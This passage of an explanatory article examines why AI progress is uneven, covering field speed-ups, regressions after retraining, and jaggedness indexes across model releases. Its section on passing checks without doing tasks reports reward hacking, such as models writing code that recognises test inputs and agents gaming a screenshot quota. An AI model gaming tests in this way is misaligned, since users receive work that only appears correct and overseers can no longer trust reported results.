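A doubled pace on the index means faster improvement on well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, without limiting the claim to such tasks. Progress on the index could speed up while work that is harder to score improves little. Google found that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end, which may reflect a different way of measuring as well as a real difference between the companies.

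### Why whole jobs speed up less than single tasks

METR researcher Joel Becker discussed the difference between test results and field results in a talk at AI Engineer Code 2025, a software conference. Both results can be right even when they seem to conflict, because METR's benchmark measures what a model can finish alone, while the 2025 trial measured what happened when developers could use AI in their existing work.

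One reason is that agents lack context. A developer who has worked on a project for years knows which odd piece of code must stay and what colleagues will reject, and often nobody has written this down. An agent has only the files and the request, so the developer must either explain the rest or fix the result. This may be partly why the developers in the 2025 trial, who already knew their projects well, took longer with AI.

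Checking takes time too. Suppose a task takes a person *t* hours, an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and briefing the agent and checking its work take *c* hours. If the person has to start again after every failure, the average time with the agent is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *t*

This saves time only if *c* is less than *p* × *t*. For a three-hour task at OpenAI's October success rate of 46%, briefing and checking must take less than 83 minutes. At the 25% success rate for serving code, the limit is 45 minutes, and at the 79% rate for monitoring training runs, it is about 2 hours 20 minutes. A failed attempt often leaves something useful, which makes delegation more attractive. However, a missed error can take far longer to fix than the original task would have taken.

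Such errors can spread to later work that builds on them. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it. It also revised fourteen others.

The slowest steps also limit how much faster a whole job can go. A research team that writes its code in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the training run. If AI makes a share *f* of a job *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

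1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Speed-up of the whole job if that share goes 10 times as fast | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

A small gain in the field is therefore weak evidence of the upper limit of a model's ability. A job may go 1.8 times as fast because the model makes half the work ten times as fast, or because it makes all of it 1.8 times as fast. Successes in the field are more informative, because a model that has finished real work can do that work, at least with the help it had.

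The formula also quantifies Mollick's point about bottlenecks. If part of a job is done ten times faster, raising that part from 50% to 65% of the job makes the whole job about a third faster, but raising it from 80% to 95% makes the whole job almost twice as fast.

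## Why new releases bring new failures

When a new model takes over a larger part of a job, people soon find it failing in ways they had not seen before. Some are new failures on tasks the older model did correctly. Others are old weaknesses that went unnoticed because nobody had given the older model that kind of work.

Five causes could explain why new releases bring new failures. Training may improve models mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer. It may also teach a model to pass the check without doing the task. Retraining may make a model worse at things the older version did well. Users may give a model harder work once it improves, and testers may drop the questions that models now answer correctly and keep the ones they miss.

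All five assume that a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. A very small language model shows how that can happen.

### A model that fails the easiest puzzle

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until they are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) invented a language for the puzzle with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for "solved". A text in this language describes the starting board in 16 symbols, then lists the tiles to slide and ends with the full stop.

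Bhatia had an ordinary algorithm, the "teacher", solve a million random boards, then trained a model on the resulting texts. The model used the same kind of network as ChatGPT and learned only to predict the next symbol. It made exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of 3,000 boards it had never seen. It solved two of the remaining four by a different route and failed on the other two. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

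Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also lost when the board was already solved and it only had to write a full stop. In both cases, it gave its first wrong move a probability of over 97%.

The training boards caused this. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. A million of them would probably include no board that easy, so the model had probably never seen one at the start of a text. It had seen easy positions near the end of every solution, but always after a long run of earlier moves that it could continue in the teacher's manner. It could therefore imitate the teacher without learning a rule that works from any board.

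Bhatia points out that a child would learn the easy boards first. The model struggled with boards that were rare in its training data, which happened to be the ones people find trivial. The puzzle shows that a model can be nearly perfect on typical cases, even ones it hasn't seen, and still fail confidently on cases that look simpler. We can't infer from it how often frontier models fail this way, because they have seen far more varied text, including plenty of easy problems, and they get further training after the imitation stage.

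### Gains where a program can check the answer

After learning to imitate text, today's models practise on tasks that a program can mark. Suppose a model fails 40% of the time both on these tasks and on tasks that only an expert can mark. If each release halves the first failure rate but lowers the second by only a tenth, the rates after three releases are 5% and 29%. The model has improved at both, but users will notice its failures on the expert-marked tasks more than they did before, because its other failures are now rare.

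A study of engineering requirements gives this explanation some support. Requirements are written statements of what a machine must do, and engineers check them for flaws before design begins because late corrections are expensive. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) used 13 requirements from a NASA design contest for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. Three reviewers agreed on the flaws in each, and the researchers then ran models over the same list 100 times.

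Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, typically found a third of the flaws. It caught about half of the ambiguous wordings, which a reader can spot in the sentence itself. It nearly always missed requirements that misstated the need behind them, which a reader can find only by thinking about the project. It also missed every unnecessary requirement in all 100 runs, though the paper's percentages imply that there was only one. The percentages also imply that there were nine misstatements and about 30 flaws in total.

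One result is evidence against this. Conformity to a writing standard is the most rule-like of the criteria, but the model also missed half of the conformity flaws and typically flagged two of the three conforming requirements by mistake.

For models to get good at a skill, somebody has to decide it is worth training, even if it is easy to check. Models still misread many clocks, for example, though their answers are easy to check. Companies also have the most data and customers in programming, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the progress there comes from automatic checking and how much from money and attention.

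### Passing the check without doing the task

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour passes the tests, whether or not it is what the trainers wanted. In 1,000 attempts at a hard programming problem, a model might solve the problem ten times and write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs 30 times. Three quarters of the rewarded attempts would then be shortcuts. On an easy problem with 600 real solutions and the same 30 shortcuts, the share would be under 5%. Training is therefore likely to teach the most reward hacking on problems at the limit of a model's ability, which is also where companies most want it to improve.

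Finding a loophole often takes skill, so a weaker model might fail such a problem openly. A stronger one can submit work that passes, and the user discovers the fault later. Two examples are the 12 screenshots that Mollick's agents learned to satisfy and the lucky reruns in Epoch AI's research test.

Neither case proves that training was the cause. A human team with a quota of 12 screenshots might have done the same, and Epoch AI could not rule out plain confusion. Settling the question would require testing the same model on tasks with a known loophole, before and after the relevant training. The companies are best placed to do that.

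### How retraining can disturb other skills

A language model uses much the same set of numbers, called weights, for every task. When a company adjusts these weights to improve one skill, it can unintentionally change others.

*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) shows that a very small change to a model's weights can improve its performance. The researchers worked on Nemotron-3.5, an open-weight model from the chip company NVIDIA, which reasoned well but made small mistakes in long tasks, such as repeating a step that had already failed. They trained it mainly on its actions and kept its reasoning close to the original. The weights they adapted changed by about 0.003% overall, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 60.7% to 69.1%. Its scores on general tests held steady. Versions from the same training run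 that had moved further from the original model solved fewer Terminal-Bench tasks.

They also found that a model can lose a skill when it is saved. Computers store weights with limited precision, so saving the finished model erases any change too small to reach the next storable value. About two thirds of this update, by size, vanished in the standard format, and 93% vanished in a compressed format that is cheaper to run. An ordinary version of the training lost most of its benefit when the model was saved. A developer who tests a repair before saving may therefore release a model that behaves differently from the one tested.

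The damage is often avoidable. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) retrained two models on questions they had got wrong. To prevent forgetting, it mixed in questions they had got right. The models improved on the difficult questions, and their general scores stayed stable. But a company can only protect the skills it tests, and no company tests everything its customers do with a model.

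### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known claim that a newer version of a model got worse is about GPT-4. In the summer of 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared its March and June versions. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers as prime, and the June version only 2.4%. Many people concluded that GPT-4 had lost much of its ability.

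In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would therefore have scored 100% without doing any arithmetic, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. They reported that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

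*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its capability had not. It explains that chatbots get their capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and costs too much to repeat. A model may have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt.

In a later revision of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) added 500 composite numbers and asked the models to think step by step.

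| Accuracy on 1,000 numbers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked for steps | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, not asked for steps | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, asked for steps | 49.6% | 76.2% |

Always guessing "prime" would now score only 50%, so the March version was actually working out some answers with this prompt. For 17,077, it took the square root and tried dividing by the primes smaller than that. The June version ignored the request for steps and answered "No". Its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to four. Most of the drop disappears when the prompt doesn't ask for steps, which supports the view that GPT-4 had lost the habit of working through steps more than the ability to identify primes. A change in how it guessed could explain the remaining nine points.

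GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In March it tended to write "No" before working through the steps, so it gave the wrong answer even when the steps led to the right one. In June it worked through the steps first. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 had improved at questions that require combining several facts.

Software that relied on the old prompt broke either way, but the distinction affects how it can be fixed. A customer can often recover lost behaviour by rewording the request, whereas only the company can restore a lost ability.

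### Newer models as reviewers and referees

Two studies from 2026 looked for the same pattern across many releases. The requirements review by Shefa and colleagues covered ten models. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as referees of a horror role-playing game, in which a player describes an action and the referee must demand a dice roll if it is risky.

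Players try to talk their way out of rolling dice. "I try to climb the wall" is neutral, but a player might add that the rough bricks make the climb easy. The 5,376 statements tested included some routine actions that needed no roll. The models hardly ever demanded an unnecessary roll, so almost all their errors came from being too lenient.

| Model | Release | Flaws found in requirements | Wrong rulings in the game |
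|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 27% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 27% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Not tested | 3.1% |

The two tests often differ on which release was better. GPT-5.5 found fewer flaws than GPT-5.4 but made far fewer wrong rulings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found twice as many flaws as its predecessor but was a slightly worse referee. This looks more like changes in separate habits, each of which retraining can improve or worsen, than a rise or fall in one general ability.

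In the requirements study, Shefa and colleagues describe progress as uneven in both companies' models, but their Claude list mixes the Sonnet and Opus lines. Within each line, every newer model found more flaws in the NASA requirements. (The abstract gives 47% for the best Claude model, but in the detailed results that figure is GPT-5's, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 33%.) The evidence of a decline is stronger for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 found the most flaws in both the NASA requirements and a second list written by students, and later versions did not make up for their misses with fewer false alarms. But GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 ranked in opposite orders on the two lists, so the choice of requirements has a large effect.

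In the game, GPT-5.4 misjudged 8% of neutral statements but 43% of those with a plausible excuse. Chen, Shen and colleagues suspect that models trained to please users treat the player's words as a story to go along with. If so, training that makes an assistant more agreeable could make it a worse referee. The newest GPT and Claude models did better than their predecessors, but Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 6.5% of rulings wrong, up from 4.7% for its predecessor, and DeepSeek's error rate rose from 2.5% with V3.2 to 10.6% with V4-Pro.

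The researchers gave every model the same prompt, so these may again be changes in behaviour that a different instruction would reverse. Some newer models' weak scores at choosing between research proposals may have the same explanation, or they may be due to chance.

### An economic model of uneven reliability

A company deciding whether to adopt a model usually knows the model's average score but little about where it fails. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (January 2026), Gans analyses this problem by imagining all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has learned the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing straight lines between neighbouring known answers.

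The true answers wander at random between those points, so the estimates get worse further away from them. For a task at *x* between known points at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

This is zero at either end and largest in the middle, and its average over a gap of length *L* is *L*/6. The known points fall at random with an average density λ, so the average gap is 1/λ. But a task chosen at random is more likely to land in a longer gap, and the average gap around such a task is 2/λ. The average error a user meets is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the error for a gap of average length.

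Gans compares the model to a bridge with spans of two metres and eight metres. The average span is five metres. Someone crossing it covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who considers anything over six metres unsafe would wrongly decide to cross if they relied on the engineer's average of five metres.

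A benchmark can mislead in the same way if it takes one question from each subject, regardless of how much work each subject accounts for. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time in a well-covered subject and 60% of the time in a poorly covered one. The benchmark average is 77.5%, but a user who does four fifths of their work in the second subject and the rest in the first will get correct answers 67% of the time.

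The main result is that a user who can't tell good answers from bad should adopt the AI only if its average error, 1/(3λ), is no higher than *q*, the average error at which using the AI is worth the same as doing without it. When the two are equal, using the AI for everything brings no net benefit. But by Gans's formulas, a user who could see the expected error on each task, and skipped the bad ones, would still get about a third of the benefit of an AI that never erred. Even an accurate average therefore leaves out valuable information about which tasks to use the AI for.

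More training raises λ and shrinks all the gaps in proportion. Doubling the number of pillars would shorten the spans to one and four metres, but the walker would still cover 80% of the distance on the long ones. Errors become smaller without becoming more evenly spread, which fits people's experience that better models still surprise them.

This assumes that training adds known points at random while users' tasks spread evenly along the line. In practice, companies train hardest on popular work, so many users may meet shorter gaps than average. Gans also assumes that an upgrade never makes any task worse, so that he can study how slowly users discover improvements. His model therefore can't explain regressions.

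### Users hand over harder work

According to the same paper, people learn where an AI is reliable only from the tasks they delegate to it. If they avoid a kind of work because an old model was bad at it, they may never find out that the new one can do it. But when a new model does unexpectedly well on a familiar task, they expect less error from it on similar tasks and start to delegate some of those too.

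Some of those tasks will be too different from anything the model does well. The table shows a hypothetical team before and after an upgrade.

| Monthly work | Tasks | Failures with the old model | Failures with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 100 | 5 | 2 |
| Harder tasks | 20 | 18, if the team had delegated them | 6 |

With the old model, the team did the harder tasks itself and saw five failures a month. It now gives those tasks to the new model and sees eight failures a month, six of them of a kind it hadn't seen before. The new model is better at both the easier and the harder tasks, and the old one would have failed 23 times on the same work. A manager who only counts complaints would wrongly conclude that the upgrade was a mistake.

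Mollick's 204-section rulebook is the clearest real example. Companies rarely publish which tasks their staff delegate to models each month, so nobody can say how many reported failures come from harder work. Harder work can't be the whole explanation, because people also report failures on old tasks such as reading a clock.

### Tests that keep the failures

Test builders tend to drop tasks that models can already do, as Humanity's Last Exam and Epoch AI's trial did. A reader who follows only the newest tests will therefore always see models struggling.

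Building a test from questions that an older model failed can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 5% of 1,000 questions, and a tester keeps the 50 that the older one missed. The older model scores zero on this new test, while the newer one should score about 95%.

Huang and colleagues have automated the search for failures. Their program, ProbeLLM, starts from questions in existing benchmarks. A language model with web search and a code interpreter then writes new ones, either on unexplored topics or as small variations on an earlier question. To choose which question to build on, the program gives each candidate a score of

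*p* + β √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of a question's variations that the tested model failed, *n* is how often the program has tried that question, and *N* is how often it has tried the question above it. The first term favors questions whose variations the model often failed, the second favors questions the program has seldom tried, and β sets the balance between them. Finally, the program groups similar failures.

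The error rate depends heavily on how well a method searches for errors. On short programming problems, the small model Llama 3.1 8B got 38% and 46% of the questions from two earlier methods wrong, and 90% of those from ProbeLLM. The model was the same each time, so none of these figures measures how often it fails in ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing models tested with the same method.

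| Model | Release | Error rate | Clusters of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 29% | 5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that failures shift to specialised topics as models improve. For example, one cluster of GPT-5.2's failures concerned hyperfine splitting in electron paramagnetic resonance (a technique for studying unpaired electrons), which few users would ask about.

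The falling error rate is good evidence of progress, but the number of clusters is weaker evidence because fewer failures would form fewer clusters even if they were just as scattered. The search found about 300 failures for GPT-3.5 and 114 for GPT-5.2, or roughly one cluster for every 19 failures and one for every 23. When other models wrote the questions, the search found ten clusters for GPT-5.2. The error rate for models from the French company Mistral fell from 81% to 57% between 2023 and 2025, but they had 16 clusters both times.

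The search method may also partly explain why the failures found are in obscure subjects. A program that looks for a strong model's mistakes using only questions with a definite answer will tend to find them in subjects like hyperfine splitting. It could not have found a failure such as writing an overlong research paper. Models later than GPT-5.2 still miscount coffee mugs in photographs, so the shift towards obscure failures seems to apply to factual questions in text, not to everything people find easy.

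### Which failures are new

Giving the same task to both models, with the same instructions, separates most of these cases.

| Cause of the failure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Training favours checkable work | Fails | Still fails, but does related tasks well |
| Training rewards shortcuts | Fails openly | Appears to succeed |
| Retraining disturbs a skill or habit | Succeeds | Fails |
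| Users delegate harder work | Fails | Fails less often |
| Testers keep the missed questions | Fails | Fails less often |

Retraining and reward hacking create new failures in the model itself. The other three causes mostly expose weaknesses it already had. Selective training is the least clear-cut of these three, because the model already lacked the ability, but the mismatch with its other skills is new and surprises users.

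Regressions seem to be less common when someone is trying to prevent them. GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.5 on only four of 37 benchmarks when both had to answer immediately, and most of the 37 cover skills that companies work on. Few companies are likely to train a model to referee a horror game. When Chen, Shen and colleagues studied that task, five of the nine main upgrades made rulings worse, about as many as would be expected by chance.

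A user can catch regressions by keeping a set of real tasks that the current model does well and rerunning them on each new release. Reward hacking is harder to catch this way. If the older model openly failed a task and the newer one passes by gaming the test, the result will look like an improvement until a person checks how it passed.

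## Whether the unevenness is shrinking

Users can keep running into new failures while models become more even overall, so a list of failures can't show whether the frontier is getting less jagged. Mollick treats the jaggedness as temporary, while Morris and colleagues expect it to last. To decide between them, we need scores for several releases on the same tasks and a measure of how widely each release's scores vary.

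Whether the unevenness shrinks could matter for jobs. Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems will mostly complement workers, who can cover for the systems' weak spots. A more even system might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly.

### How the jaggedness index works

A score of 60% may be superb on one test and poor on another, so the index that Morris and colleagues proposed in January 2026 starts by comparing each score with people's:

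*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. A *z* of 2 means the model is two standard deviations above the average person. Values beyond a chosen limit, such as 3 or −3, count as the limit, so that one hugely superhuman skill doesn't swamp everything else. The index *J* is the standard deviation of the model's *z* values across *N* tasks, where *m* is their average:

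*J* = √( Σ(*z* − *m*)² / *N* )

*J* is therefore 0 for a model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task.

The worked example uses two Gemini models and two tests: the 2025 AIME, a 15-question American contest for strong high-school mathematicians, and the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles.

| | Mathematics | Grid puzzles | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | |
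| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 41% (*z* = −1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) | 75% (*z* = 0.47) | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z* values. The newer model improved at both tasks, but much more at its weaker one, so *J* fell by about 0.6.

### How far to trust it

Morris and colleagues offer the example only to show the method, and a different pair of tests could have given the opposite result. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reproduces Google's scores for the same two models on 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor on all of them. The gap between the AIME and ARC-AGI-2, the harder grid puzzles, shrank from 83 points to 64. But the gap between a set of very hard contest problems and a test of reading computer screens grew from 11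 points to 49.

Across all 17 benchmarks, the standard deviation of the raw scores fell from about 30 points to 22, which agrees with the two-task example. These scores aren't adjusted for human performance, though, and they come from Google's own evaluation report for the newer model.

A model can also improve on every task and still become more uneven. The *z* values below are invented.

| Task | First release | Second release | Third release |
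|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Mathematics | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Reading charts | −0.5 | −0.2 | 3.5 |
| *J*, with a limit of 3 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0 |
| *J*, with no limit | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.03 |

The second release is better at everything, but its programming has moved well ahead of its chart reading. The third is about as uneven as the second, yet its index is zero because all three values are over the limit. That zero is reasonable as a measure of whether the model still has weak spots by human standards, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the model's skills had evened out.

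The tests' maximum scores also affect the index. Full marks on the AIME would put a model 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, but full marks on the grid puzzles would put it only 1.57 above. A model with full marks on both would therefore have an index of 0.47, entirely because of this difference between the tests. As models approach full marks on both, their indexes will approach 0.47, whatever happens to their abilities elsewhere.

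### Ten human abilities

One way to avoid convenient choices of task is to take the list from an outside source. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of human ability tests. It scores ten abilities out of 10 points each, and a total of 100 would mean matching a well-educated adult. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that because the theory fixes the abilities in advance, a system can't pass by excelling at a favourable few.

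| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten measures, but the standard deviation of the scores rises from 2.7 to 3.1, so the model became both better and more uneven. Part of the reason is that four of GPT-4's scores were zero and so didn't differ from one another.

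Fourati gets a different picture from nearly the same numbers. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, so 90 and 10 average 50, just as 50 and 50 do. The harmonic mean, which punishes low scores, gives 18 for the first pair and still 50 for the second. Both belong to a family of averages:

*M* = ( (*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n* )^(1/*p*)

Here *p* = 1 gives the ordinary average and *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. GPT-4's score is about a quarter of its ordinary average, while GPT-5's is about two fifths, so the newer model is more balanced on this measure.

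The results differ because the measures capture different kinds of unevenness. The standard deviation measures how far apart the scores are, while Fourati's averages depend mostly on how close the weakest scores are to zero. The averages are also very sensitive to small differences near zero. The calculation replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 16% at *p* = 0 (the geometric mean). Using a thousandth instead would give 31%.

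Scores for newer models would help, but in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published scores for later models. How uneven those scores were would depend heavily on long-term memory, which includes recalling a conversation from yesterday. A model with full marks on the other nine abilities and zero on long-term memory would have a standard deviation of 3.0, almost the same as GPT-5's. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can hide such a gap, and recommend publishing the score for every ability.

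### Six Gemini models on the same tests

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) provides the best repeated measurement. It began with a standard adult intelligence test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, scored 136 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 50 for perceptual reasoning. With a limit of 3, those scores give a jaggedness index of about 2.7, close to the maximum possible for three scores.

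Human tests were too easy in some areas and too hard in others to track progress, so the researchers wrote nine harder ones. One asks the model to reverse strings of up to 1,600 numbers, and another asks what is missing from a picture. The researchers gave the nine tests to six Gemini models. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published scores, with each test counting equally.

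| Model | Average score | Standard deviation | Share of errors on the three visual tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% | 19 points | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 20 points | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 17 points | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 15 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 93% | 10 points | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 8 points | 93% |

The scores have moved much closer together, and the remaining errors have become far more concentrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro makes few errors on these tests, and nearly all of them involve pictures. Humanity's First Exam similarly found that most errors on its easy questions were visual.

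Some of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, because scores on four tests reached 100% and could rise no further. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect these tests to be of little use for future models. But the lowest score on any test also rose, from 29% with the first model to 80% with the last.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues interpret their results more pessimistically, arguing that slow progress on visual tasks may reflect limits in how companies build models. They stress that models solved algebra puzzles about balanced scales more easily in words than in pictures. That was true for years. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, scored 62% on the worded version and 28% on the pictures. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% on both, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental limit, at least for that task. Scores for finding what is missing from a picture rose more slowly, from 53% to 80%.

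A harder visual test gives more support to the pessimists. *GestaltBench* (2026), from November, tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole image. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 3 points higher overall than Gemini 2.5 Flash, gaining 37 points on one kind of task and losing 33 on another. GPT-5.5 scored almost 7 points lower than GPT-5.1.

General capability indexes can't establish whether the unevenness is shrinking. Epoch AI's index rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 162 for Claude Fable 5, but it measures overall capability, and its separate scores for mathematics and software cover only two subjects.

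### People as the yardstick

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", so a critic could argue that the index describes people as much as models. If language models were the standard, people would look jagged, since they can read a clock but can't reverse 1,600 numbers.

The result depends partly on how much people's scores vary. In September 2026 the best model was 24 points behind people on ClockBench. That would put it three standard deviations below the human average if people's scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, but only one below if the standard deviation were 24 points, even though the model's own score would be the same.

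The index also depends on which people the testers choose. In the Gemini example, the mathematics average comes from contest entrants and the puzzle average from a more ordinary group. Suppose the testers had used ordinary adults for both, and that these adults averaged half a point on the AIME with a standard deviation of one point. Both models would then be far over the limit in mathematics, and the index would fall from 2.01 to 1.26. Without the limit, it would fall only slightly, from 6.86 to 6.64.

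Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, say that earlier efforts lack robust comparisons with humans. They propose testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, using the same instructions and tools as the model. Each system would then get a profile showing what share of these people it beats at each of ten mental abilities. So far they have published only invented profiles to show what the results might look like.

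They would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, whereas the jaggedness index, as Morris and colleagues describe it, compares a model alone with unaided people. The software around a model can greatly change its score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with the testers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

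The objection is strongest when people use the index to explain what models are. It is weaker when they use it to decide what to delegate, because people guess a model's abilities from what they find hard themselves, and the index measures how badly that guess will fail. Even then, evenness may be the wrong goal. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue that a weaker system with predictable failures is easier to use than a stronger one with unpredictable failures. Similarly, they say, it is more useful to know that an athlete can clear two metres than that she has cleared 85% of her jumps. By that standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors are less of a problem than their concentration suggests, because a user can learn to check its work on pictures.

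No index based on average scores per task will detect the local failures described in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. Two models with the same average could differ greatly in how often these failures occur.

### What would support each view

If Mollick is right, the index should fall even on new tasks that testers choose before seeing how the latest models do, and the lowest scores should approach human level. The Gemini results suggest this is happening, but they come from old tests on which the models already score near the maximum.

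Naam and Kruer would expect scores to converge on tasks with checkable answers, and to spread out again once judgement tasks were included. All nine of the tests given to the Gemini models have right answers, so they would predict the narrowing too. To distinguish their view from Mollick's, researchers would need to put tasks such as choosing between research proposals on the same scale, with enough human scores to calculate an average and a standard deviation.

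If Mitchell is right, or Morris and colleagues are, the index should jump back up whenever testers replace exhausted tests with new ones that people find easy. *GestaltBench* provides some evidence for this, as does a study in which Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on a shared set of mental abilities. They found bigger differences between abilities than between companies' models. If rival companies' models have similar weak spots, the cause is more likely to be something the companies share, such as their methods or data. But a single round of testing can't show whether those weak spots are fading.

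Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that some people judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst, and so disagree about how fast it is improving. On the Gemini tests, the best score rose from 96% to 100% while the worst rose by 51 points, so someone who followed only the worst score would have seen much more progress.
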